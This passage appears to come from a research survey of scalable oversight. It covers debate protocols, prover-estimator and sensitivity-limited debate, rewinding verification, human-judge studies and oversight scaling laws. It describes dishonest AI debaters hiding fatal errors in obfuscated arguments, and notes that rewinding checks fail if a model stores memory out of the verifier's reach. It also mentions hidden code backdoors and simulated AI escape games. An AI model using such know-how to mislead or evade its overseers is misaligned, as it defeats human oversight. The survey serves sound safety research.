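The Claude pair did much worse on 513 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a harder test of expert knowledge. Haiku accepted 32.1% of Sonnet's wrong initial answers without a change, but only 25.0% of its right ones. A user who trusted the accepted answers would have gained nothing from the checking. GPT-5.5 with Gemini 3.1 Pro as verifier did better, accepting 36.9% of wrong answers and 73.5% of right ones. Haiku may have lacked the knowledge to challenge important claims, but the results do not show why it did worse.

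No human took part in these simulations. The verifier also chose its own questions, followed no evidence threshold and could accept an answer without asking anything, so the results do not test the two theorems. To find out how well people can carry out such checks, Zhang and colleagues propose giving reviewers the same claims and the same time limit under three conditions. Some reviewers would check the whole claim at once, some would check small pieces of evidence supplied in advance, and some would request each piece from the model. Time spent choosing what to check would count towards the limit.

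## How recursive and adversarial checking works

A manager may not know a subject well enough to choose the right step of an argument to check. A second AI system could choose for her if it were rewarded for finding faults in the first system's argument. She would then only have to settle the point on which the two systems still disagreed. Researchers have developed this idea mainly as mathematics, so they can calculate how many questions a person has to answer and state the conditions under which the result is correct.

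### Criticising the criticism

In the simplest version, one model writes an argument, a second criticises it, and a third checks the criticism. For the triage report, the critic might object that the trial's percentages are shares of real emergencies, not of all patients. The third model would then check in the trial report which group the percentages are based on.

The third model is useful because a critic rewarded for finding faults can also be rewarded for inventing them. Suppose the critic raises 20 objections and half of them are right. If the third model upholds 90% of the right ones and 10% of the wrong ones, the reader receives nine good objections and one bad one, instead of ten of each. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) reports that the developers of DeepSeekMath-V2, a 2025 model for mathematical reasoning, used this kind of loop on a large scale in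 training.

Such a loop has no natural end, since the third model's verdict is also an argument that a fourth model could criticise. More rounds do not guarantee a better result, because all the models may miss the same flaw, such as the trial's exclusion of elderly patients. A more useful procedure needs a rule for when the exchange stops and who then decides.

### Narrowing a dispute by debate

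*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes having two AI systems debate a question. They defend different answers and take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit. A person then decides which system gave the most true and useful information. Only one system can win, so each has a reason to expose the other's mistakes. Developers would train a model by having it play both sides and rewarding the winner.

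Later papers call the debaters Alice, who defends a claim, and Bob, who attacks it. Suppose Alice claims that the triage tool will prevent 300 missed emergencies a year. Bob replies that the trial's percentages are shares of real emergencies, while Alice insists that they are shares of all arriving patients. Bob then points to a table on page 12 that divides by emergencies only. The manager reads one heading on that page and knows who is right, without reading the rest of the trial report. If Bob had instead attacked the assumption that the trial's patients resemble this hospital's, the debate would have ended with a question that the manager could not settle by looking something up.

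Debate works only if debaters find it easier to tell the truth than to lie. Leike, Krueger and colleagues call this the method's central assumption in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018), and ask whether it holds for statements that are hard to fact-check.

Irving and colleagues tested debate using a judge program trained to recognise a handwritten digit from a few pixels of its image. The debaters saw the whole image, argued for different digits, and took turns revealing one pixel. The judge was right 59.4% of the time with six randomly chosen pixels and 88.9% with six pixels from a debate. With four pixels, debate raised its accuracy from 48.2% to 85.2%. Part of the gain may come from having the judge choose between two digits instead of ten. Lying was also harder than it would be in a debate conducted in words, because the debaters could choose which pixels to show but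 could not invent any.

In theory, debate lets a judge settle questions whose full proofs are too long to read. Suppose the question is whether White can force a win within 20 moves from a certain chess position. A written proof would have to answer every possible defence, and nobody could read it all. In a debate, one side plays White, the other plays Black, and the judge looks only at the final position. With perfect play on both sides, White wins within 20 moves if and only if White can force a win in that many moves.

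Irving and colleagues show that debate between perfect players can settle any question in PSPACE. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve, given unlimited time, with memory that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's length. A judge who reads a single written argument can settle only the questions in NP, where every "yes" answer has a proof that is quick to check and whose length is limited in the same way. Most researchers believe that PSPACE contains far more problems than NP, although nobody has proved it.

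### Treating people as an oracle

This mathematical model represents a person as an oracle, a source that answers any yes-or-no question. One question might be whether catching one emergency justifies ten false alarms. The debaters and the judge can question the oracle but cannot see how it reaches its answers. Researchers measure a debate's efficiency partly by how many questions the oracle must answer, since a person's time is expensive.

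The oracle's answers also define what is correct. A debate succeeds if it reaches the conclusion that would follow from the person's answers to all the relevant questions, even if some of those answers are mistaken. The oracle always gives the same answer to the same question, while a hospital board might answer differently another day. Proofs about debate therefore show how to extend a person's judgement to arguments too long for anyone to read, but they don't show whether that judgement is good.

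### Cross-examination

*Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) examines how little of a debate the verifier has to read. It covers questions that a circuit can answer. A circuit is a network of gates, each of which takes two bits (0s or 1s) and produces one. An AND gate produces 1 only if both inputs are 1, and an OR gate produces 1 if at least one input is 1.

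Suppose Alice claims that a circuit outputs 0 and Bob claims that it outputs 1. They can settle the dispute by tracing the circuit backwards from its last gate. If that is an AND gate, Alice can be right only if one of its inputs is 0, so she names that input. If the input comes from an OR gate, Bob can be right only if one of that gate's inputs is 1, so he names it. They continue until they reach a single bit of the original data, and the verifier looks it up. The verifier reads one bit for each layer of gates and one more at the end, so a circuit with many layers requires a lot of reading.

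Cross-examination avoids this. The idea comes from Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, in *Writeup*, an account of research on debate at OpenAI in 2019. It helped against debaters who used an ambiguous term, such as "missed emergency", and decided what it meant only after hearing the objection. For a circuit, it works like this:

1. Alice writes down the output of every gate.
2. Bob names one gate whose output does not follow from its two inputs. If Alice's own record ends in 1, Bob names the last gate.
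3. The verifier reads which gate Bob named, then reads Alice's output for that gate and its two inputs, and checks whether they fit.

If Alice's final output is false, at least one gate must be wrong, because correct data and gates would have produced the true output. If her record is correct, any gate Bob names will pass the check.

In a circuit with 2²⁰ gates (about a million), Bob needs 20 bits to identify one gate. The gate's output and two inputs take three more, so the verifier reads 23 bits in all. In general, the verifier reads at most log₂(size) + 3 bits, where "size" is the number of gates. If the million gates were arranged in 1,000 layers, tracing backwards would take 1,001 bits.

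Brown-Cohen and colleagues then apply cross-examination to the judge. In an ordinary debate, the judge reads the whole exchange and follows a procedure to decide who won. That procedure is also a computation, so Alice can write out its steps and Bob can name a wrong one. The verifier then checks that one step instead of reading the exchange. A debate is efficient if its length and the judge's work grow no faster than a fixed power of the question's length. Every problem that an efficient debate can decide therefore needs only logarithmically many queries, so doubling the size of the judge's procedure adds only one bit to what the verifier reads.

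A verifier can use each bit it reads to choose between two places to look next, so a verifier that reads 10 bits has only about a thousand places where it might look. If a million bits of data all affect the answer, it has to read at least about 20 bits. Choosing at random where to look would save at most a few bits.

The bound on queries depends on the size of the judge's circuit as well as the amount of data, so the paper's figure of "only around 20 queries" for a million bits of data, however complex the problem, is too optimistic in general. If the circuit's size grew with the cube of the data, it would have about 2⁶⁰ gates and the verifier would read 63 bits. That is still very little for the verifier, but Alice would have to write down about a billion billion values, and Bob would have to find the wrong one among them.

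The proof assumes that the debaters are all-powerful, so they can always do this. It also assumes that the question has an exact definition that a circuit can compute. Brown-Cohen and colleagues list limited debaters and questions to a human oracle as open problems for their result. The number of bits also doesn't measure how hard each check is. In the triage argument, Bob could name the step from the trial's patients to the hospital's. The manager would then have only one step to examine, but it would be the hardest in the report.

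### Arguments whose flaw nobody can find

Real AI systems are not all-powerful, so Bob can struggle to find a flaw. In *Debate update*, a 2020 post, Barnes and Christiano describe tests of debate with human debaters and judges. They fixed several problems with the rules, but found that a dishonest debater could often build an argument with a fatal error that was very hard to locate. They called these obfuscated arguments and had no remedy for them.

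A standard example is a very large number that is the product of two secret primes, which are numbers with no factors except 1 and themselves. A quick calculation, the Miller–Rabin test, can show that the large number is not prime without revealing its factors. Nobody knows a fast way to find those factors, and the widely used RSA encryption system depends on this.

Now suppose Alice claims that the number is prime. She splits the possible factors into ten ranges and claims that none of the ranges contains an actual factor. Both debaters can run the quick test and learn that at least one of these subclaims is false, but neither can tell which. Bob picks a range, Alice splits it into ten smaller ones, and they repeat this until a person checks whether one particular number is a factor. Bob wins only if every range he picks contains a factor, which requires him to find one.

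The judge can't rule against Alice whenever Bob says he suspects a flaw but can't find it. If the number were prime, an honest Alice could present the same list of ranges, and a dishonest Bob could still claim to suspect a flaw.

Bob could choose at random, but with ten ranges at each of six levels and one false subclaim each time, his chance of reaching the flaw would be one in a million. Alice could instead write out the whole argument, without splitting it, in steps that a person could check. For a large computer program, she would have to write documentation that explained every line and answered every plausible criticism in advance, which debate was supposed to make unnecessary.

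### Asking the critic for probabilities

In prover-estimator debate, Bob no longer has to find the flaw. The main account is Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, a revised version of a 2025 paper. Bob estimates how likely each subclaim is to be true, and Alice has to show that an estimate is wrong:

1. Alice answers the question, and Bob estimates the probability that the correct answer is yes.
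2. Alice states whether Bob's latest estimate is too high, too low or about right, and splits the claim into subclaims.
3. Bob gives probabilities for the subclaims. These imply a new probability for the claim itself, which may differ from Bob's earlier estimate. On average, Alice gains points if it differs in the direction that Alice predicted and loses points if it differs in the other direction.
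4. Alice picks one subclaim, and steps 2 and 3 start again with it.
5. At the last level, the comparison uses a person's answer instead of Bob's estimates.

Suppose Alice splits a false claim into ten subclaims, exactly one of which is false, and neither debater can tell which. Bob gives each a 90% chance of being true. Whichever Alice picks is probably true, so Bob's estimate is wrong by only ten percentage points. If Alice does this again at the next level, Bob's estimate will be wrong by about one point. Alice gains almost nothing, so an argument whose flaw nobody can find no longer wins.

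Some true arguments can also lose. Suppose Alice honestly supports a conclusion with 100 true subclaims, all of which must be true for the conclusion to hold. Bob can pretend that exactly one subclaim is false and that each is equally likely to be the false one. This would make the conclusion certainly false, yet Bob would still give each subclaim a 99% chance of being true, which is only one percentage point too low. Alice can gain very little by challenging any single estimate, even though Bob is completely wrong about the conclusion.

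The method therefore protects an honest Alice only if the argument is stable, meaning that small errors in Bob's probabilities for the subclaims don't cause a large error in the probability for the conclusion. The number ρ (rho) measures this sensitivity. If Bob's probability for each subclaim is wrong by at most some small amount, the probability for the conclusion is wrong by at most ρ times that amount. In the argument with 100 necessary subclaims, ρ is 100. It is much lower if the conclusion would still hold despite several errors. For example, if many overlapping tests support the claim that some code works, doubt about one test hardly matters.

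Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest Alice can win against any Bob if she can supply a stable argument and knows the answers to its subclaims. They also prove that for every dishonest Alice, there is a Bob who can keep her score low on average without needing vastly more computing power. Alice loses with an unstable argument even if it is true. Rejecting a true argument is safer than accepting a false one, but this requirement rules out many mathematical proofs, where one wrong line can invalidate the whole proof. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that debaters could prove mathematical subclaims in Lean and use the debate for the rest.

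The result is far from a practical method. The bound on Bob's computing grows more than eightfold with each extra subclaim at a level, and with ten subclaims it includes a factor of about a billion. The proof shows that a good Bob exists but not how to build one, because the construction uses the true answers to all the questions. The guarantee also holds only on average over many questions, not for each one. Bob's best strategy depends on Alice's, so developers would have to retrain Bob several times for every change to Alice. An earlier version of the proof defined stability in a way that made the main theorem wrong, but the team has since corrected the error.

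### Ruling out fragile arguments

Li and colleagues, a team that includes several of the same researchers, published a simpler protocol in October 2026. Bob does not have to estimate any probabilities of truth:

1. Alice splits the claim into subclaims and states which are true. A rule that everyone accepted beforehand must lead from these answers to the claim.
2. Bob calculates how sensitive the conclusion is to errors in the subclaims. If the sensitivity is above an agreed limit, Alice loses immediately.
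3. Otherwise, Bob picks one subclaim at random, using probabilities from the same calculation, and the debate continues with that subclaim.
4. After a fixed number of levels, a person judges the one subclaim that is left. Alice wins if the person's answer matches Alice's.

In the paper's example, Alice is an AI agent defending a statistical assumption in its social-science project. Everyone agrees to accept the assumption if a majority of the 99 published papers on the subject are correct and support it. Alice says that 66 papers meet both conditions. If the majority claim is false, at most 49 papers do, so Alice must have wrongly counted at least 17 of the 66. Bob can pick one of the 66 at random and, without knowing anything about the papers, have at least about a one-in-four chance of picking one that Alice wrongly counted.

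If Alice claims only 50 papers, a single mistake would overturn the majority, and Bob would have to check all 50 to be sure of finding it. The same calculation for other numbers shows how quickly the task becomes easier:

| Papers that Alice claims, out of 99 | Fewest that must be wrong if there is no majority | Chance that one random pick is wrong | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1 | 2% | 50 |
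| 55 | 6 | 11% | 9.2 |
| 66 | 17 | 26% | 3.9 |
| 80 | 31 | 39% | 2.6 |

The sensitivity is 1 divided by the chance in the third column. It is the same quantity as ρ in prover-estimator debate, and mathematicians call it fractional block sensitivity. Bob calculates it by giving each subclaim a weight so that any group of errors large enough to change the conclusion has a total weight of at least 1. The sensitivity is the smallest possible sum of all the weights that meets this condition. In the example, each of the 66 papers gets a weight of 1/17, so any 17 weights add up to 1 and all 66 add up to about 3.9.

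The weights can also be unequal. Suppose the hospital will accept a forecast only if the main trial and at least two of three smaller studies support it, and Alice says all four do. An error about the trial alone would change the conclusion, so the trial gets a weight of 1. Among the smaller studies, two errors would be needed to change it, so each gets a weight of ½. The weights add up to a sensitivity of 2.5, so Bob picks the trial 40% of the time and each smaller study 20% of the time. Whether Alice is wrong about the trial or about two of the smaller studies, Bob has a 40% chance of picking an error.

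Each pick leads to another round, so Bob's chance of reaching an error that a person can see falls with every level. If the sensitivity is at most ρ at each of *d* levels, his chance is at least 1 in ρ*ᵈ*. With a sensitivity of 4 and three levels, this is 1 in 4³, or 1 in 64. Repeating the debate 191 times would catch a false claim with 95% probability. Each debate would end with one question for a person, making 191 questions in total. If every claim had 99 subclaims, checking the full tree would take 99³, or 970,299, questions.

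In the prime-number argument, a single factor in any range would refute Alice's claim, so with ten ranges the sensitivity is 10. If the agreed limit is 4, Alice loses without anyone looking for a factor. She would also lose with that list if she were honest and her number really were prime. She would then need an argument with a sensitivity within the limit, which may not exist.

The guarantees are stronger than those of prover-estimator debate because they hold for each individual question, and each debater's best strategy is to be honest and follow the protocol, whatever the other does. Bob must understand how the argument fits together but need not know which subclaims are false.

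Li and colleagues also prove that no other method that can only question the oracle can do much better. When every split in an argument has a sensitivity of at least ρ, and all the final questions are different, any such method needs a number of questions roughly proportional to ρ*ᵈ*. In the example with three levels and a sensitivity of 4, being right 95% of the time would take at least 58 questions. This holds even if Bob is honest and helps the judge. A better method would have to use knowledge of how people reach their judgements or exploit the limits on Alice's computing power, and nobody has yet shown how to do either.

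The rule in the first step deserves as much attention as the calculation, because someone has to decide that a majority of papers is the right standard and that a large trial and a small survey should each count as one paper. The papers may also all rest on the same mistake. If the person judging them makes it too, Alice will win even if Bob picks a wrong paper every time.

### Checking an AI system without an opponent

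All these forms of debate need a critic that is able and willing to expose a lie. Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, doubt that developers can count on having two equally able systems, at least one of them truthful. Guan, Kalai and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding*, add that people need oversight most when they do not know whether they can trust any AI system. Training may also fail to find the honest strategy, even if, as defenders of debate can argue, the rules make it the winning one. And two copies of the same model may overlook the same error.

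Both papers therefore use a single untrusted prover. Computer scientists have studied single-prover proofs since 1985, and for ordinary computations these proofs can settle the same class of problems as debate. But the classical methods need a complete mathematical description of the computation, and nobody has one for human judgement. Other researchers have proved that no efficient single-prover method works for every computation that consults an oracle. If the result depends on every oracle answer being right, the verifier has to check them all.

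Chen and colleagues avoid this obstacle by requiring one of two conditions. Either the computation must be robust, meaning its result stays the same even if a small share of the oracle's answers are wrong, or the oracle must follow a fairly simple algebraic formula (a polynomial of low degree). A standard encoding can put a database into that form, but human judgement has no known formula, so a method that consults people has to rely on robustness. Chen and colleagues suggest that developers could make a task more robust by rewording each question or by asking several people and taking the majority answer. This would correct scattered mistakes but not ones that everyone makes.

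Suppose a result could change only if more than 5% of the oracle's answers were wrong. The prover lists all the answers and proves that the result follows from them. If the result is false, more than 5% of the listed answers must be wrong, so checking 59 at random gives a 95% chance of finding a wrong one. The same 59 checks are enough whether there are a thousand answers or a billion.

This works only if the prover cannot change the list after learning which answers the verifier wants to check. In Chen and colleagues' protocols, the prover first sends a short mathematical summary of the list, which its later answers must match. The fastest versions rely on cryptography that protects only against provers with limited computing power. Guan and colleagues are wary of relying on cryptography because AI systems have recently produced results, still under review, that would undermine some of its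 assumptions if correct.

Guan and colleagues' method, which they call rewinding, relies on the verifier's control of the computer running the AI model. Once the model has fixed its list of answers, the verifier saves the model's state, asks about one answer, restores the saved state, and asks about another. After each restoration, the model has no memory of the earlier questions, so it cannot adapt its answers to them. The method fails if the model can store anything where the verifier does not erase it, such as in a file or on a website. An agent with internet access would therefore have to be disconnected during the check.

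Robustness is closely related to sensitivity, because a conclusion that survives errors in any quarter of its subclaims has a sensitivity of at most 4. Proofs with a single prover therefore rule out the same sort of fragile argument as debate does. They also need the whole computation laid out in advance, whereas Alice can decide how to split each claim during the debate.

Guan and colleagues tried rewinding on a task based on the 2018 experiment with handwritten digits. The oracle was again a program that guesses a digit from six pixels. Each computation ran the oracle on many random sets of six pixels from one image and checked whether most of its guesses were a certain digit. The computations ranged from 256 guesses to about 67 million. The verifier consulted the oracle a median of about 76 times regardless of the number of guesses, and a cheating prover would have had less than a one-in-a-trillion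 chance of getting a false result accepted. For the largest computations, the prover did about 60 times as much work as running them directly would have taken.

The verifier could use few checks because the votes were not close. Guan and colleagues selected 50 images for which, in the smallest version, at least an eighth of the guesses could be wrong without changing the result. In a typical case, about 30% could. All the provers in the experiment were honest, so it did not test the protection against cheating, which rests on the mathematical proof. Guan and colleagues also note that the verifier could have estimated the majority from a similar number of random guesses, without a prover. The protocol becomes necessary when the computation does more than count the answers, or uses earlier answers to choose later questions, and the experiment tested neither case.

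## Where automated checking stops and how reliable the last judge is

A debate over the triage report might end with one question for the hospital's manager, and the proofs about debate treat her answer as correct. That is only one of four ways in which a chain of checks can end:

- *At an exact check.* If the remaining dispute is whether 3% of 10,000 is 300, a calculator settles it.
- *At a claim that a person can judge directly.* The manager turns to page 12 of the trial report and reads whether the percentages are shares of all patients or only of emergencies.
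- *At the end of a budget.* The manager's afternoon is over. She has to decide on the evidence she has, or reject the claim if it has not reached a threshold she set in advance.
- *Where further splitting no longer makes judgement easier.* She can split the question of whether the trial's patients resemble her own into questions about age, illness and severity. But she would still have to decide how much each difference matters, which is about as hard as the question she began with.

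The main doubt about an exact check is whether it was the right check to run. In the other three cases, the result depends on how well someone judges whatever automated checking leaves unsettled.

### The regress of checkers

An old sceptical argument about knowledge also applies to checking. For the triage report, it goes like this:

1. The manager should accept the report only if a checker's verdict gives her good reason to.
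2. A verdict gives her good reason only if she has good reason to think the checker is reliable.
3. Only another checker's verdict could give her that reason.
4. Checkers cannot vouch for themselves, or for each other in a circle.
5. Nobody can complete an endless series of checks.

It follows that the manager never has good reason to accept the report. The same reasoning applies equally to a human expert's report, a calculator's answer and the manager's own reading of page 12. Anyone who thinks people sometimes have good reason to believe something must therefore reject at least one premise.

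Lewis Carroll described a similar regress in logic in "What the Tortoise Said to Achilles" (1895). Achilles shows the Tortoise a short argument from geometry:

- *A:* Things that are equal to the same thing are equal to each other.
- *B:* The two sides of this triangle are equal to the same thing.
- *Z:* The two sides of this triangle are equal to each other.

The Tortoise accepts A and B but not Z. Achilles asks him to accept a further premise, C, that if A and B are true, Z must be true. The Tortoise agrees, but now wants another premise, that if A, B and C are true, Z must be true. Achilles keeps adding premises, and the Tortoise never has to accept Z.

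Philosophers usually conclude that a rule of inference is not just another premise, and that at some point a reasoner has to apply the rule. Lean's kernel applies its rules when it checks a proof, without needing a further line that declares them valid. A reader who trusts the result relies on those rules and on the kernel's code.

### Three replies

One reply is that the manager doesn't need a second checker for every verdict, because the first checker's record can support its verdicts. Suppose the hospital tests a model on 300 old claims now known to be true or false, and the model judges all of them correctly. If the model's real error rate were 1% or more, it would have less than a 5% chance of doing this. This reply depends on the answer key being right, new claims resembling the old ones, and the model behaving the same way when nobody is testing it. People had to check the answer key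 too, but they may have had better evidence, such as records of which patients turned out to have emergencies.

Another reply is that agreement between checkers is evidence that they are right, provided they fail independently. Suppose three people separately read a seven-digit number from a faded page and write down the same one. Their manager can trust the number without knowing how good their eyesight is, because three careless readers would hardly ever make the same mistake. But if the page has a misprint, all three will copy it. Language models often share errors too, so someone has to measure how independent they are by comparing their mistakes on questions with known answers. This reply therefore often depends on an answer key as well.

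The remaining reply is to treat some human judgements as the standard of correctness, as the theory of debate does with its human oracle. This works for the claim that catching one emergency justifies ten false alarms, because the hospital's board has the authority to decide that, though it assumes that the board's answer is stable and that only its considered judgement determines what is correct. It does not work for the forecast of 300 prevented emergencies. If the manager wrongly judges that the trial's patients resemble her own, treating her judgement as the standard will not help the patients whose emergencies the tool misses.

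For factual claims, researchers need to measure how often the last judge is right. They can do this by testing people or models on claims whose truth is already known.

### Judging one step at a time

In 2020, the research organisation Ought tested whether people could evaluate an argument if each of them saw only one step. For each of 51 film reviews by Roger Ebert, an expert read the whole review and wrote a claim about it that was either very likely true or very likely false. The expert supported the claim with subclaims, and the subclaims with short quotations. A second expert added quotations meant to undermine each step.

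The judges had not read the reviews. Each judge saw one step and estimated how likely its claim was to be true, given the subclaims or quotations offered to support it. Several people judged each step, and Ought accepted the main claim only if their combined estimate was high enough at every step.

Judges who saw only the main claims guessed correctly for 20 of the 51, no better than chance. Ought then analysed 49 full arguments, 24 for true claims and 25 for false ones, with about four steps each. The results depended heavily on the rule for combining estimates:

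| A step passes if | True claims accepted | Accepted claims that were true | Verdicts that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearly every estimate is above 29% | 38% | 90% | 67% |
| About three-quarters of the estimates are above 50% | 50% | 60% | 59% |
| The median estimate is above 75% | 25% | 60% | 55% |

Rejecting every claim would have been right 51% of the time. The best rule Ought found was right 69% of the time, but Ought chose it after seeing the results, so it would probably do worse on new arguments.

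The combined verdicts were unreliable partly because judges of the same step disagreed widely. Judges also tended to believe what they read, and their average estimate of the probability that a claim was true was usually above 50% even for false claims. Because every step had to pass, a sound argument failed if any one of its steps was wrongly rejected.

Under the rule in the middle row, Ought examined nine false claims that had passed and 12 true ones that had failed. Judges had overlooked missing evidence in eight of the nine. One of these claims was that a reviewer was glad a film's political statement had spread around the world despite a ban in China. The subclaims established that the film made political statements and that the reviewer was excited about its spread. But the reviewer was excited about the film's artistic treatment of history, not its politics. The second expert could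 not explain that gap because they could reply only with quotations.

Half of the 12 rejected true claims had ambiguous or indirect evidence. A reviewer might spend two paragraphs describing what makes a film innovative without calling it innovative, and a few short quotations would not convey the overall effect. In these cases, splitting the argument had removed information that made the claim easy to judge. A person could have read the whole one-page review in a few minutes. Ought expected larger arguments and written objections to help, but had not tested either.

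### Early trials of debate

A judge in a debate usually sees the whole exchange, and each debater can point out what the other left out. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) had people choose between answers to reading-comprehension questions without seeing the passage. Two debaters who could see it defended different answers. For comparison, other judges heard from a single consultant, whom the researchers told to defend the right answer half the time and the wrong one otherwise.

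*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) used a similar task with language models as debaters, and tested both people and weaker models as judges. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) had people with differing prior beliefs judge factual claims about COVID-19.

| Trial | Debaters | Judges | Right after debate | Right in the comparison |
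|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues | People | People | 84% | 74% (consultant) |
| Michael and colleagues | Models | People | 78% | 80% (consultant) |
| Khan and colleagues | Models | People | 88% | 60% (no help) |
| Khan and colleagues | Models | Models | 76% | 48% (no help) |
| *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* | Models | People | 70.1% | 60.0% (consultant) |

Models had no advantage as debaters in 2023, perhaps because they debated badly. Judges gave them 1.6 on a scale from 1 to 5 for engaging with their opponents' arguments, compared with 2.5 for human debaters. Even after debates between people, judges who were at least 95% confident were right only 88% of the time.

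Two features of these trials favour debate. First, the consultant is wrong half the time by design, so a judge who always trusts the consultant does no better than chance. In the COVID-19 trial, the accuracy of judges with mainstream beliefs fell from 63.4% to 55.9% after they heard from a consultant. A real AI system would usually defend the answer it had reached itself, which might be right far more often. Second, the reading-comprehension judges could not see the passage, so some of the benefit may have come from the quotations rather than the criticism.

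*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) extended the tests to mathematics, programming and logic, with weak models as judges, and found smaller gains. It also let the consultant choose which answer to defend, a setup called open consultancy. According to *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025), debate had no consistent overall advantage over open consultancy. Judges did better with debate when the stronger model was wrong, but worse when it was right.

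### When a critic helps a weaker judge

In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) removed both features that favour debate. They let the judge see the whole problem and the proposed answer, and had the stronger model defend its own answer. A critic then stated whether it agreed and why. The problems were 976 programming tasks and 120 visual puzzles from the ARC-AGI-2 test, so the researchers could determine exactly which answers were right.

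All the participants were models. The score in this table is macro-F1, which gives equal weight to recognising right and wrong answers. The last two columns give the share of the judge's correct verdicts for which it had worked through the problem itself.

| Stronger model and judge | Task | Change in score from debate, in points | Own checking, without a critic | Own checking, with a critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
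| Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | +15.7 | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and 3 Flash | Puzzles | +14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Qwen3.5-122B and 35B | Programming | +14.0 | 99% | 98% |
| gpt-oss-120B and 20B | Programming | +1.4 | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | Programming | −0.2 | 67% | 53% |

The first three gains are statistically significant, though the gain for the larger Qwen pair fell to 7.3 points when the judge had simpler instructions. The last two changes could be due to chance.

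Elasky and colleagues propose that debate helps when the critic is better than the unaided judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge tests the critic's objections instead of just summarising them. Both conditions held for the three pairs that improved, and neither held for the other two. Five pairs are too few to separate the effects of the two conditions, or to rule out that more capable models simply benefit more.

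Where debate helped, judges accepted wrong answers 7.3 to 10 percentage points less often, and their scores ended within three points of the critic's. The judges were therefore about as reliable as the critic, which had no instructions to mislead them. Further rounds of argument made no measurable difference, so a single independent critique would have achieved almost the same result with less computation.

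A developer could use the two conditions to predict whether a critic will help before relying on it. But testing whether the critic is better than the judge requires problems with known answers, such as programming tasks. Elasky and colleagues leave open whether the method works on fuzzier questions that lack known answers, such as whether a trial's patients resemble a hospital's.

### Judges who already know the model's answer

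Recchia and colleagues studied people who knew the model's answer and had been told only that it was "correct most of the time, but not all of the time". In their first study, 192 people each answered four two-choice questions about law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. The model's initial answer was right for three of the four.

Participants were right about 55% of the time on their own and 71% after talking to the model. They would have been right 75% of the time if they had always accepted its initial answer. Half of them first read arguments that the model wrote for both answers. Reading them did not improve accuracy overall, but this half did better than the other on questions where the model was wrong.

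The second study gave people much more opportunity to find mistakes. Over several weeks, 106 freelancers each answered 48 questions. For each one, they saw GPT-4's answer and explanation, then spent about 20 minutes researching the question online. GPT-4's answers were again right 75% of the time. Half the freelancers also received GPT-4's suggestions about what to look up. That group was right 73% of the time and the other group 74%, so neither did better than always accepting GPT-4's answer.

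After their research, participants in both groups were more confident in the model's answer, even when it was wrong. Confidence rose even among those offered $15 for each correct answer. Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and favour evidence that supports one's existing beliefs. Participants may have found support for one claim in an explanation and treated it as support for the whole answer. All of them had recorded their own estimate before seeing the model's answer, but this did not prevent the problem.

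Ten other people researched the questions without AI and averaged 73%. Two of them scored higher than all 106 people in the main study, and two scored lower than almost everyone. The group is too small to show that people do better alone, but the spread suggests that seeing the model's answer may have brought the scores of both good and bad researchers closer to the model's.

The GPT-4 suggestions may have failed because they were poor. Experts thought only about 40% of them were likely to help. A better critic might have produced a gain like the one Elasky and colleagues found. But the judges in that study were models working on problems they could check themselves, whereas the judges here were people who knew little about the subjects.

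An earlier experiment, by Bowman and colleagues in 2022, gave a more hopeful result. People talking to a language model answered difficult questions better than the people or the model could alone. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the data and found that, on questions of factual knowledge, people who exchanged more than one message with the model were less likely to be right. Much of the gain may have come from people giving their own answer when they knew it and accepting the model's otherwise. That strategy will help less as models become able to answer nearly every question their users can.

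These trials differ on how much an opposing argument helps. In all of them, though, explanations given without an opposing argument tended to increase the judges' agreement with the answer, even when it was wrong, whether the judges were people or models.

### When the judge is much less capable

In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) examined how oversight changes as the gap in ability between the judge and the model it oversees grows. They had models of different abilities play four games in which an overseer tries to stop an opponent, and measured each model's general ability by its Elo rating on Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare models' answers. Elo is a scale from chess on which a player rated 400 points above another should win about ten games out of 11.

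General ability did not count equally in every game, so Engels and colleagues fitted lines relating a model's general rating to its success in each role. They then estimated how often an overseer would succeed against an opponent with a general rating 400 points higher:

| Game | What the overseer has to do | Estimated success |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Pick the right answer after hearing both sides | 51.7% |
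| Mafia | Identify a hidden enemy through group discussion | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Find a deliberately hidden fault in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI system from escaping in a simulated story | 9.4% |

Debate has the highest estimated success rate, but a judge who picked at random would succeed 50% of the time, while random play almost never succeeds in the other games. As the gap widens, the estimated success rates generally fall further, and debate's approaches 50%.

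One encouraging result was that more capable models were better judges of debates, while more capable debaters were no better at misleading judges. Recchia and colleagues point out that the questions stayed equally difficult, so the better judges may simply have known more of the answers. To rule this out, the questions would have to become harder as the judges improved.

The estimates already allow for overseeing the stronger model in stages. A trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which then becomes the checker for the next, as in the regress of checkers. Every stage has to succeed. Suppose the rules of a game give the overseer an advantage worth 400 points, and general ability helps both sides equally. The chance of successfully overseeing a model 400 points stronger would be:

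| Stages | Chance that each stage succeeds | Chance that all succeed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 76% | 58% |
| 3 | 82% | 56% |
| 4 | 85% | 52% |

Adding stages makes the gaps smaller and each stage safer, but it also creates more chances to fail, so two stages are best here. If the rules favoured neither side, a single stage would succeed 9% of the time and two stages only 6%. The calculation treats the stages as independent. If a fault that one checker missed also made the next checker worse, the chance of success would be lower.

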